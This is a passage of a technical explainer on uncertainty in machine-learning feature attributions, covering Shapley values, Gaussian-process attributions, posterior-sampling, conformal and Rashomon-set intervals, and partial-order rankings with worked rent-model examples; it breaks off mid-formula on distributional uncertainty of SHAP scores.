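# Uncertainty in feature attributions: Gaussian processes, sampled explanations and uncertainty sets

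## Feature attributions, Gaussian processes and what an error bar can mean

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, the amount by which that feature moved the prediction up or down from a reference point. Most software reports these numbers without error bars, although they depend on a limited training set and often on a random approximation. A growing literature, which *RoSHAP* (2026) surveys briefly, studies how much the numbers vary, and some papers report an interval or a whole distribution for each feature. But the "uncertainty of an attribution" can mean several things, and an interval built for one of them may be far too narrow for another.

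### One prediction and its Shapley values

Suppose the linear model $f(x) = 1000 + 200x_1 + 100x_2$ predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, from its floor area ($x_1$) and number of rooms ($x_2$). Both features are standardised, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. For a flat that scores 1 on both, the model predicts 1,300 euros, 300 more than for an average flat. The obvious attribution is 200 for area and 100 for rooms. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) call coefficient times feature value a reasonable attribution for linear models, but warn that it hides a comparison against a feature value of zero. Tree ensembles and neural networks have no such coefficients.

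For those models the usual tool is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint enterprise and which Lundberg and Lee popularised in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. It needs a set of $d$ players and a game $v$, a rule that gives every coalition $S$ of players a payoff $v(S)$. Chen and colleagues use the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

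$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. Rozenfeld (2024) recounts in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: the shares add up to the total, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each game.

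That last axiom matters most here, because it goes with linearity. The weights depend only on the size of the coalition, never on the payoffs. So one can stack all $2^d$ payoffs in a vector $\mathbf{v}$ and write the Shapley values as $\boldsymbol\phi = A\mathbf{v}$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix, the Shapley operator. With two features and the payoffs in the order $\varnothing, \{1\}, \{2\}, \{1,2\}$,

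$$A = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, derive the operator from a weighted regression instead: $A = (Z^\top W Z)^{-1} Z^\top W$. Each row of $Z$ marks the members of one coalition with ones, and the diagonal matrix $W$ holds the weights $(d-1)/\bigl(\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)\bigr)$. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up to the full coalition's payoff. In this form, payoffs must be measured from $v(\varnothing)$, because the row of $Z$ for the empty coalition is all zeros. The regression is useful because it can still be computed when only a sample of the coalitions is available.

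### Which game?

A model is not a game. It wants a value for every feature, and somebody has to decide what it should output when only the features in $S$ are known. Two answers dominate. The marginal game keeps the known features at their observed values and averages over the others as they occur in the population at large:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional game averages only over cases that agree with the known features:

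$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Large flats tend to have more rooms, so we assume the two features are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8. The marginal game does not use this correlation. Its payoffs are 1000, 1200, 1100 and 1300, and $A$ turns them into 200 and 100, the obvious answer from before. Under conditioning, an area of 1 gives an expected room value of 0.8, so the payoff for area alone is 1280 euros. By the same reasoning, the payoff for rooms alone is 1260. The Shapley values become 160 and 140. Rozenfeld's closed formula for two correlated features gives the same numbers. It also shows an odd result that critics of conditioning often raise: if rooms are removed from the model, so that $f(x) = 1000 + 200x_1$, the conditional game still attributes 80 of the 200 euros to rooms.

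Marginal averaging also has a flaw, because it runs the model on inputs that cannot occur, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. He still firmly prefers the marginal game, arguing that conditioning treats correlation as causation. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for learning what the model computes, and conditional values for learning which information it depends on, including a protected attribute that influences the model through correlated features. Their view seems more useful, since the two games measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two games give the same values only when the features are independent.

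The choice matters for error bars because more data will not close the gap between 200 and 160, and an interval around either number gives no information about the other. Choosing an attribution method raises the same problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Using the conditional game in practice also requires estimating a conditional distribution for every coalition. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that two current packages, shapr and xplainfi, return conditional importances without intervals of established coverage, while recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for tree models, default to the marginal game. Chau and colleagues build their Gaussian-process method on the conditional game.

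### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. It is determined by a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input, and a covariance function, or kernel, $k(x,x')$, which describes how strongly the values at $x$ and $x'$ vary together. The standard example in *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of Garnett's textbook *Bayesian Optimization*, is the squared exponential kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\tfrac12|x-x'|^2)$. Under this kernel, function values are nearly equal at nearby inputs and nearly uncorrelated at inputs more than about three units apart.

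This distribution is the prior, the belief about the function before any data. Now suppose there are observations $\mathbf{y}$ at inputs $X$, each equal to the function value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With a prior mean of zero, the updated belief, or posterior, is again a GP, with mean and covariance

$$\tilde m(x) = k(x,X)\,(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y},$$

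$$\tilde k(x,x') = k(x,x') - k(x,X)\,(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X,x').$$

Here $K_{XX}$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. As an example, take a single observation, $y = 2$ at $x = 0$, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and the squared exponential kernel. At $x = 0$ the posterior mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.45. One unit away, the mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.84. Three units away, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is back at 1.00, so the observation has almost no effect there.

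The covariance formula does not contain $\mathbf{y}$, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the width of a GP's error bars depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the outputs. In practice people tune the kernel to the data, so the outputs do affect the width indirectly. Even so, a GP with a badly chosen kernel gives narrow error bars wherever it has plenty of data, whether or not its predictions there are right.

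GPs are popular for uncertain attributions because of one elementary fact. If $\mathbf{v}$ is Gaussian with mean $\mathbf{m}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and $A$ is any fixed matrix, then

$$A\mathbf{v} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(A\mathbf{m},\; A\Sigma A^\top\bigr).$$

Averaging a function over its inputs is linear in the function, and the Shapley operator is linear in the payoffs. So if $f$ is a GP, the payoffs are jointly Gaussian, and so are the attributions, which are called stochastic Shapley values. In slides on the same work, Sejdinovic, Chau and Muandet (2024) compare this exact calculation with the alternative of drawing many functions from the posterior and explaining each one separately.

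The argument so far has a gap, because the matrix rule covers only finitely many function values and an average or a derivative involves infinitely many. *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression Generalizes Linear PDE Solvers* (2022) warns against simply extending the rule to this case, and justifies the extension by assuming that the operator is continuous. *Images of Gaussian and other stochastic processes* (2023) proves a version for a wider class that includes unbounded operators. For the payoffs, Chau and colleagues need only the mild condition that the sampled functions are integrable. Non-linear steps are a more serious limit. Ranking the features makes the result non-Gaussian, and so does taking absolute values, which is a common way to summarise importance over a whole dataset.

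### Where the randomness comes from, and what the target is

*$\phi$-Table* (2025) lists five things that make attributions vary, including perturbation draws, background samples and the fitted predictor. It helps to distinguish three sources of variation when reading an error bar.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which function generated the data, and it arises because training data is limited. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a flexible class of models can drastically change its prediction for a rare input without changing any other prediction on the dataset. The training loss barely changes, so near-optimal models can disagree widely about the explanation. More data helps if it falls in the right region.

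Estimation uncertainty comes from evaluating too few coalitions. A model with 30 features has over a billion coalitions, so software samples some and solves the regression on those. The resulting error would exist even if the model were perfect, so more computing removes it but more training data does not. Chau and colleagues cite evidence that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, which means halving an error bar takes four times as many coalitions. They also warn that the word "posterior" can mislead. Their method and an earlier one, BayesSHAP, both produce a "posterior" over Shapley values, but BayesSHAP treats the model as fixed and measures only the sampling error.

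An attribution can also be unstable because it changes quickly between nearby inputs. Suppose a tree model adds 150 euros to the rent once the floor area passes 50 square metres, and a flat is listed at 49.8. Even though everything about the model is known and every coalition has a payoff, a second measurement of the flat could shift the attribution for area by 150 euros, because the randomness is in the input. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Biessmann and Hausser, 2025) traces the variance of an explanation to perturbations of both the inputs and the model parameters, using a first-order approximation for the analysis. In this approximation, the derivatives of the explanation replace $A$ in $A\Sigma A^\top$. The approximation fails at a jump like the one at 50 square metres, where there is no useful derivative.

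Which of these belongs in the error bar depends on what the attribution is supposed to describe. Marx and colleagues distinguish model auditing from scientific inquiry. An auditor asks how a particular climate model uses CO2 emissions to predict temperature. The target is the trained model's attribution, $\phi(\hat f)$, and limited training data adds no uncertainty because $\hat f$ is already fixed. A scientist asks how emissions explain temperature. The target is then what they call the optimal explanation, $\phi(f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the model with the lowest expected loss in the class. If the class contains the process that generated the data, $f^*$ is that process. Otherwise $f^*$ is only the best available approximation, and even a perfect interval for $\phi(f^*)$ describes the approximation rather than the process.

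When a bank must tell an applicant why its scoring model led to a rejection, the error bar should show estimation uncertainty and leave out alternative models. A geneticist using the same kind of plot to look for clues about a disease needs model uncertainty. A bar that reflects only the sampling of coalitions will look reassuringly short to the geneticist because it omits that uncertainty.

### Coverage and width

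An uncertainty set is a set of attributions meant to contain the target with a stated probability. A band is a common special case with one interval per feature. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the set contains the target. Width is the length of a band's intervals, and size is the equivalent measure for sets of other shapes. Coverage and width are only useful together, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the target but doesn't narrow down its value.

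"Stated probability" has two readings, and they differ in what counts as random. A confidence set $C$ with error rate $\alpha$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(\phi(f^*) \in C\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The true function is fixed, and the set varies with the training data. Over many training sets, a 95 percent procedure catches the target at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the true function happens to be. A credible set instead satisfies

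$$P\bigl(\phi(f) \in C \mid D\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The data $D$ are now fixed, and the function varies according to the posterior. For a GP, the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a 95 percent credible interval.

A credible interval has its stated coverage on average over functions drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for any particular function. In the earlier example of a GP with a single observation, the 95 percent interval three units from that observation runs from about −1.94 to 1.98. If the actual functions vary ten times as much as the prior assumes, that interval contains the true value only about one time in six. This is why it is so important to test Bayesian bands on problems with known answers.

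Intervals that each have 95 percent coverage will together contain the whole attribution vector less often, about 60 percent of the time with ten features and independent errors. Averaging coverage over inputs can also hide failures on unusual ones. A band that always succeeds on the common 90 percent of flats and fails half the time on the unusual 10 percent has 95 percent coverage overall. Wider intervals on the unusual flats would serve its user better, but a method's overall coverage doesn't show whether it widens them there.

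### Uncertain explanations and explanations of uncertainty

A related line of research uses almost the same words for a different task, which is to divide the model's uncertainty about its prediction among the features. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, give the example of a diagnostic system that should show a doctor which input patterns make it unsure. Each feature still gets one number, but that number is now its contribution to a variance, an entropy or the width of a prediction interval. According to *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), the choice of game determines which aspect of the uncertainty is attributed. Some of these methods also include the noise in the outcome itself, which no amount of data removes. The posterior of a GP's underlying function leaves that noise out, as does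 any attribution band derived from it.

In the rent model, the prediction can be fairly certain while the attributions are quite uncertain. Suppose the coefficients come from a least-squares fit, each with a standard error of 50 euros, and the intercept is known. Because area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8, the errors in their coefficients have a correlation of −0.8, so the data determine the sum of the two effects much more precisely than each effect's share of it. In the marginal game, the attributions are then 200 ± 98 for area and 100 ± 98 for rooms, while the prediction is 1,300 ± 62.

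In the other analysis, the payoff of a coalition is the variance of its original, uncertain payoff. Area and rooms are each worth 2,500 alone but only 1,000 together, because their errors largely cancel. Each feature's Shapley value in this variance game is 500, whereas the variance of its attribution is 2,500. Chau and colleagues prove that, in general, the variance of a Shapley value is not the Shapley value of the variance, because the former also involves the covariances between payoffs.

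Some methods deliberately treat the uncertainty of an attribution as an attribution of uncertainty. Schiller and colleagues use a scheme by Bley and co-workers that explains each model in an ensemble, computes the covariance matrix of the explanations, and takes its diagonal as the attribution of predictive uncertainty. They say the two can be equated if the attribution method is linear in the prediction and its attributions add up to a conserved total, which rules out LIME and versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling. The rent example meets both conditions, but the diagonal entries sum to 5,000 while the variance of the prediction is 1,000. The difference comes from the off-diagonal entries, which sum to −4,000 and are left out of a plot with one bar per feature.

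## Sampling models and collecting their explanations into sets

The most direct way to estimate the uncertainty of an attribution is to train the model many times, explain each trained model and report how much the explanations vary. Marx and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. They generated data from a linear model in which only the first of three features has any effect, but the second is highly correlated with it. They then took 100 subsamples of the data and explained the best-fitting linear model for each. The fitted models consistently gave the first feature too little importance, and the variation between explanations did not reveal this bias because all the models shared it.

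As a remedy, they propose three ways to construct a set of explanations, each with a proof that the set contains the optimal explanation with a stated probability. The proofs rely on different assumptions, and the probabilities are averages over different things.

### Draws from the posterior

The Bayesian construction needs a prior over functions and a way to draw functions exactly from the posterior. Draw $T$ models independently, compute the attribution $\phi(f_t)$ of each, and sort the $T$ values. The interval runs from the $k$-th smallest to the $\ell$-th smallest, where

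$$k = \left\lfloor \tfrac{\alpha}{2}(T+1) \right\rfloor, \qquad \ell = \left\lceil \left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)(T+1) \right\rceil.$$

The proof is an argument about ranks. Given the data $D$, the true function $f$ follows the posterior, so its attribution $\phi(f)$ behaves like one more draw alongside the $T$ computed ones. Line up all $T+1$ values in order. If there are no ties, $\phi(f)$ is equally likely to occupy each of the $T+1$ positions, because nothing distinguishes it from the other draws. It falls inside the interval when at least $k$ and at most $\ell-1$ of the computed values lie below it. That accounts for $\ell-k$ positions, so

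$$P\bigl(\phi_{(k)} \le \phi(f) \le \phi_{(\ell)} \mid D\bigr) = \frac{\ell-k}{T+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only raise the probability.

For a 95 percent interval with $T=39$, the formulas give $k=1$ and $\ell=39$. The interval is the full range of the draws, and its coverage is 38/40, exactly 95 percent. With 38 draws, the formulas still give $\ell=39$, but there is no 39th value, and even the full range covers only 37/39, or 94.9 percent. So 39 is the smallest usable number of draws. With $T=100$, $k=\lfloor 2.525 \rfloor = 2$ and $\ell = \lceil 98.475 \rceil = 99$, and the coverage is 97/101, or 96.0 percent.

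Many applications use fewer draws than this, and the choice of ordered values for the band then has a larger effect on its coverage. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains neural networks that classify disturbances in mains voltage. It states the same formula for any exchangeable draws, meaning draws whose joint distribution does not depend on their order. But the paper's software took interpolated percentiles of 20 draws, and its nominal 90 percent bands contained new draws only 82 percent of the time. The rank formula would have used the smallest and largest of the 20 values, and the range between them contains a new draw with probability 19/21, or 90.5 percent. An ensemble of five networks cannot get near 95 percent, because even its full range contains a sixth network's attribution with probability 4/6.

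The stated probability is also an average over possible sets of $T$ draws. One set may give an interval that contains 97 percent of the posterior, and another may give one that contains 89 percent. With 39 draws, about 9 percent of intervals contain less than 90 percent of the posterior, and with 100 draws fewer than 1 percent do. Sampling also widens the interval on average. If the attribution for area in the rent model has a Gaussian posterior with mean 200 euros and standard deviation 50 euros, the exact interval is 200 ± 98 euros, while intervals from 39 or 100 draws extend about 107 euros to either side on average. Closed formulas avoid this extra width when the attribution is linear in a GP, but sampling works for any explanation that a computer can evaluate, including ranks and absolute values.

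It does have to evaluate the explanation exactly. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs, so two runs on the same network differ. Chen, Yu and colleagues split the variance of such an explanation $R$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \theta]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \theta)\bigr].$$

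The first term is model uncertainty and the second is estimation uncertainty. LIME is run once per sampled network, which gives only the total uncertainty, so a reader can't tell whether more training data or more perturbations would narrow the resulting band. Running LIME several times per network would separate the two terms.

### When the posterior is only approximate

Exact posterior sampling is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers usually use approximate samples. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) sample networks with methods such as the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, or Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. They compute a heatmap for each sampled network and combine the heatmaps into an "intersection" map of what the networks agree on and a "union" map of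 everything that some of them use. They also found that the heatmaps can form distinct groups. A clustering algorithm sorted the heatmaps for one image of trousers into seven groups. An interval that spans two such groups also contains the gap between them, where there may be no plausible model.

Chen, Yu and colleagues prove a bound that shows what extra draws can and cannot fix. Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations under the exact posterior and $Q$ the distribution under the approximation. Take any numerical summary of an explanation that changes no faster than the explanation itself, and average it over $S$ draws from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this average differs from the true mean under $P$ by at most

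$$W_1(P,Q) + D_R\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2S}}.$$

$D_R$ is the largest distance between two possible explanations. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move explanations to turn $Q$ into $P$. For $\delta = 0.05$, going from 20 to 2,000 draws cuts the second term from $0.30\,D_R$ to $0.03\,D_R$. The first term does not change, and estimating it would require the exact distribution, which is unavailable. The bound applies only to averages, so the quantiles that define the bands need a separate analysis.

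The same paper checks how often its bands contain held-out draws from the same sampler. Coverage matched the expected share to within 0.1 percentage points for Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble, and fell short by 1.4 to 2.4 points for the Laplace approximation. The paper acknowledges that this check does not compare the bands with the true posterior. By the rank argument, a sampler with a hundredth of the correct variance would do equally well on it.

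In that study, the Laplace posterior has precision matrix $sF + \delta I$, where $F$ estimates the curvature of the training loss and $\delta = 100$ is a prior precision. Chen, Yu and colleagues set $s = 1.75 \times 10^{10}$ because at that value the confidence of the sampled predictions matched their accuracy on validation data. Where $sF$ dominates, the standard deviation of the weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$. The width of the explanation bands therefore depends heavily on a constant tuned to the predictions, and calibrating the predictions does not guarantee that the attributions are calibrated.

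Approximations that take less computation leave out more of the uncertainty. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) sample only the last layer of the network, which reduces the computation for a whole distribution of explanations to about that of one ordinary explanation. This treats the earlier layers as certain, so the bands don't include any uncertainty about them.

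### Calibration on simulated datasets

Marx and colleagues' second construction avoids the posterior altogether. It borrows from conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of prediction intervals by looking at past errors. Past errors of an explanation are not available, because nobody ever observes a true explanation, so the method simulates them:

1. Train a model $\hat f$ on the real data and compute its attribution $\phi(\hat f)$.
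2. Draw $T$ models $f_1, \dots, f_T$ from the prior.
3. For each $f_t$, keep the real inputs and simulate new labels from $f_t$.
4. Train a model $\hat f_t$ on each simulated dataset, with the same procedure as in step 1, and record the error $s_t = \lVert \phi(f_t) - \phi(\hat f_t) \rVert$.
5. Let $\tau$ be the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(T+1) \rceil$-th smallest error, and return all attributions within distance $\tau$ of $\phi(\hat f)$.

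If the real data-generating function is also a draw from the prior, the real error is exchangeable with the $T$ simulated ones, so the rank argument applies again, but on one side only. With $T=100$, the radius is the 96th smallest error and the coverage is 96/101, just over 95 percent. Nineteen simulations would be enough for a valid 95 percent set. This construction can also detect a shared bias like the one in the opening example, because it compares each fitted model with a known truth rather than with other fitted models.

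The guarantee, $P(\phi(f) \in C) \ge 1-\alpha$, is weaker than the Bayesian one because it does not condition on the observed data. It averages over functions drawn from the prior and over the datasets they would produce. Marx and colleagues point out that a set containing 95 percent of the prior's attributions would also satisfy it, even though such a set ignores the data. Their set is usually much smaller, but the real labels affect only its centre. The radius depends on the prior, the inputs and the training procedure. It is the same whether the labels fit the model well or badly, so it cannot be used to detect a problem with a particular dataset's labels.

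The harm from a wrong prior depends on the training procedure. In a linear model with coefficients $\theta$ and noise $\varepsilon$, the error of a least-squares fit is $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$, which does not involve $\theta$. If the noise level is right, the simulated errors are therefore correct even when the prior for $\theta$ is badly off. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, adds an error of $-\lambda(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}\theta$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinkage. This term grows with the true coefficients, so a prior concentrated on small coefficients gives too small a radius when the true ones are large. The dependence is harder to work out for a neural network, and Marx and colleagues concede that it is difficult to choose a meaningful prior over the weights.

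### The extremes among near-optimal models

The frequentist construction needs no prior. It needs a learning-theory result called uniform convergence: with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the training loss $L_n(f)$ and the expected loss $L(f)$ differ by at most $\epsilon_n$ for every model in the class at once. When that event occurs, the optimal model $f^*$ satisfies, for any other model $f$,

$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon_n \le L(f) + \epsilon_n \le L_n(f) + 2\epsilon_n.$$

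The first and last steps follow from uniform convergence, and the middle one follows from the optimality of $f^*$. So the training loss of $f^*$ is within $2\epsilon_n$ of the lowest achievable, and the explanations of all models within that limit include $\phi(f^*)$. The set of near-optimal models is called a Rashomon set, after Leo Breiman's name for the observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

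Reporting an interval requires the smallest and largest attributions in this set. To find them, Marx and colleagues minimise $\lambda\phi(f) + (1-\lambda)L_n(f)$ for a range of weights $\lambda$, repeat this with the sign of $\phi$ reversed, and keep the most extreme attributions whose models stay within the loss limit. For neural networks this problem is non-convex, and the optimiser may miss more extreme models, which would make the interval too narrow and void the guarantee. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now enumerate the whole near-optimal set for decision trees and generalised additive models, but can only sample part of it for rule lists and neural networks.

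Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, solve the linear case exactly. For squared loss, the coefficient vectors $\omega$ whose training loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\delta$ form an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution $\hat\omega$. An attribution that is linear in the coefficients, $a^\top\omega$, then ranges over

$$a^\top\hat\omega \pm \sqrt{\delta\; a^\top M^{-1} a}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X.$$

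In the rent model, where area and rooms have correlation 0.8, this gives $200 \pm 1.67\sqrt{\delta}$ for area. If the model's typical error is 200 euros, the minimum loss is 40,000, and the standard errors of 50 euros imply a sample of about 44 flats. A tolerance $\delta$ of 8.6 percent of the minimum loss then reproduces the ordinary 95 percent interval, 200 ± 98.

Uniform convergence requires a much larger tolerance because it must hold for every model in the class and every data distribution. In Marx and colleagues' bound for linear regression, $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas the tolerance behind the ordinary interval shrinks like $1/n$. Because the width is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, halving the frequentist interval takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the ordinary one. As expected, the frequentist intervals are by far the widest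 in tests.

A tolerance chosen by eye can also make the set too small. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tested near-optimal sets of random forests on four reference datasets at six sample sizes. Without an adjustment for finite samples, the sets left out models that they needed to contain. Intervals that accounted for model uncertainty but not for the error in estimating each model's variable importance never captured the true importance for all the models concerned.

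The differences between the three constructions are easiest to see side by side:

| Construction | Requires | Probability averages over | Fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior draws | Prior and exact posterior sampler | The true function given the data, and the draws | An approximate posterior or a wrong prior |
| Simulated datasets | Prior and training procedure | Functions from the prior, their datasets, and the simulations | A wrong prior |
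| Near-optimal models | Valid $\epsilon_n$ and exact optimisation | Training datasets, for one fixed true function | Too small a tolerance or missed extremes |

### One interval per feature

So far the target has been a single number. Ten separate 95 percent intervals are all correct about 60 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only half the time if each fails on a different 5 percent of occasions.

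The standard correction is a union bound, which gives each of $d$ intervals an error rate of $\alpha/d$ so that the total cannot exceed $\alpha$. For ten features this means 99.5 percent intervals, which are 43 percent wider if the errors are Gaussian. The minimum number of draws for the sampled intervals also rises, from 39 to $2d/\alpha - 1$, which is 399 for ten features and 31,359 for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image.

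Two of the constructions can avoid this. The conformal set is already joint if the distance in step 4 compares whole attribution vectors, although an ordinary Euclidean distance gives every feature the same half-width. Marx and colleagues suggest a union bound for the frequentist intervals too, but it seems unnecessary there because they prove that $f^*$ lies in the near-optimal set with probability $1-\alpha$. Whenever it does, the intervals contain all of its attributions simultaneously.

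Separate intervals also lose information. The upper ends of the two intervals in the rent model add up to 496 euros for area and rooms together, far above the 300 ± 62 euros that the data support. The loss matters most when a reader wants to compare two features, because overlapping intervals do not show whether one feature could outrank the other.

### Asserting only the orderings that good models share

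Readers mostly use attributions to make this kind of comparison, and Laberge and colleagues object that a mean with a variance does not help them do so. They trained five neural networks on 1,000 points from a known function that treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, then explained the prediction at a point where the two are equal, so a fair explanation would give them equal importance. Across the networks, $x_2$ had a mean attribution of 4.65 with a variance of 0.46, and $x_1$ had a mean of 3.90 with a variance of 0.34. Sorting by the mean puts $x_2$ first, and it is unclear how large the variance must be before a reader should stop believing that order. Averaging the ranks also put $x_2$ first, with a high consensus score of 0.87 out of 1, but the one network that put $x_1$ first had the second-lowest test error of the five.

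Part of this problem comes from the summary rather than the sampling. The variances of two attributions don't determine the variance of their difference, but it can be estimated from the sampled models. One can also count that four of the five networks put $x_2$ first. Laberge and colleagues reject majorities because majority preferences between pairs of features can form a cycle. Suppose one model ranks area above rooms above the age of the building, a second ranks rooms above age above area, and a third ranks age above area above rooms. Then two of the three models put area above rooms, two put rooms above age, and two put age above area.

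They therefore assert a statement only if every model in the near-optimal set agrees with it. First they check the sign of each attribution and drop any feature whose sign is in dispute. For the remaining features, with agreed signs $s_i$ and $s_j$, feature $i$ is less important than feature $j$ if

$$\sup_{f}\; \bigl(s_i\phi_i(f) - s_j\phi_j(f)\bigr) \le 0,$$

where $f$ runs over the near-optimal set. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs remain incomparable. In the toy example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rank above $x_3$ but not above each other, and the irrelevant feature $x_4$ drops out. Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in the partial order also holds in the rankings by average attribution and by average rank, as long as the averaged models all belong to the near-optimal set. So their method withholds claims but never contradicts those rankings.

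The condition applies to the difference between two attributions, so it keeps the dependence between them that separate intervals lose. For the flat in the rent model, the difference between the attributions of area and rooms ranges over $100 \pm 3.16\sqrt{\delta}$. All near-optimal models rank area first as long as $\delta$ is below 1,000, or 2.5 percent of the minimum loss. Above that, some models rank rooms first, and the most accurate of these have a typical error of about 202.5 euros, compared with 200 for the best model.

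*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that such reversals are unavoidable with correlated features. Swapping two inputs of a trained model swaps their attributions, and most common model classes, including neural networks and random forests, contain the swapped model. The paper derives from this symmetry that training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to the models and stable. The theorem is a good argument for allowing ties and gaps in rankings, but it establishes only that the opposing models exist. How much accuracy they lose depends on the data.

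The results therefore depend on the tolerance. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of statements that survive against the tolerance and pick a value by eye, often at a bend in the curve. They acknowledge that nobody knows what a good value is. If the tolerance came from a valid confidence set, all the orderings asserted under perfect consensus would be true of the optimal model at once, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Marx and colleagues' $2\epsilon_n$ provides such a tolerance, but it may be so large that few orderings survive.

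One of the method's three applications uses additive models of 1,446 house prices, where a model is good if its error is at most 200 dollars above that of the best-fitting model. In all good models, overall quality is the main reason for the high predicted price of one of the most expensive houses. For the cheapest house, the missing garage lowers the best-fitting model's prediction, but its effect is positive in some good models and negative in others, so the explanation leaves it out. Agreement among the good models does not show that they are accurate. The expensive house sold for 466,000 dollars, but they predicted between 350,000 and 415,000. Noise in the price may explain the gap, but so may a fault shared by all models in the class.

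The second application concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It gave a 6 to a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences and a 3 to a 54-year-old white man with three. Laberge and colleagues fitted kernel regressions to the published scores and attributed the difference between the two men's predicted scores to the features. In the best-fitting model, race accounts for part of the difference. If models whose regularised loss is up to 2 percent higher are also included, the sign of the attribution to race becomes uncertain, but age remains the most important factor. This does not show that COMPAS is independent of race, because, as Laberge and colleagues note, the fitted models use seven features and the real tool uses 137.

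For random forests the method considers all forests that contain at least $m$ of 1,000 trained trees. The smallest possible attribution is then the average of the $m$ smallest single-tree attributions, which is quick to compute. On census data about incomes, the chosen error limit gave $m = 798$. For one woman with a low predicted income, none of these forests gave gender an important role, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relies on gender. That conclusion goes much too far, because any two forests with at least 798 of the same 1,000 trees share at least 596, so they can hardly disagree. The restriction guarantees that every forest considered is accurate enough, but it leaves out other accurate forests, which makes consensus easier to reach.

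### Sets for an unknown feature distribution

All these sets vary the model and hold the game fixed, but the feature distribution used in the game is usually an estimate too. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the classifier fixed and examines how far its Shapley values can move as this distribution varies.

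They assume independent yes-or-no features, so that one probability per feature describes the whole population. Their example is a classifier with three features $x$, $y$ and $z$ that accepts a case if at most one of them equals 1. For a case in which all three are 0, the Shapley value of $z$ is

$$\phi_z = \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_xp_y),$$

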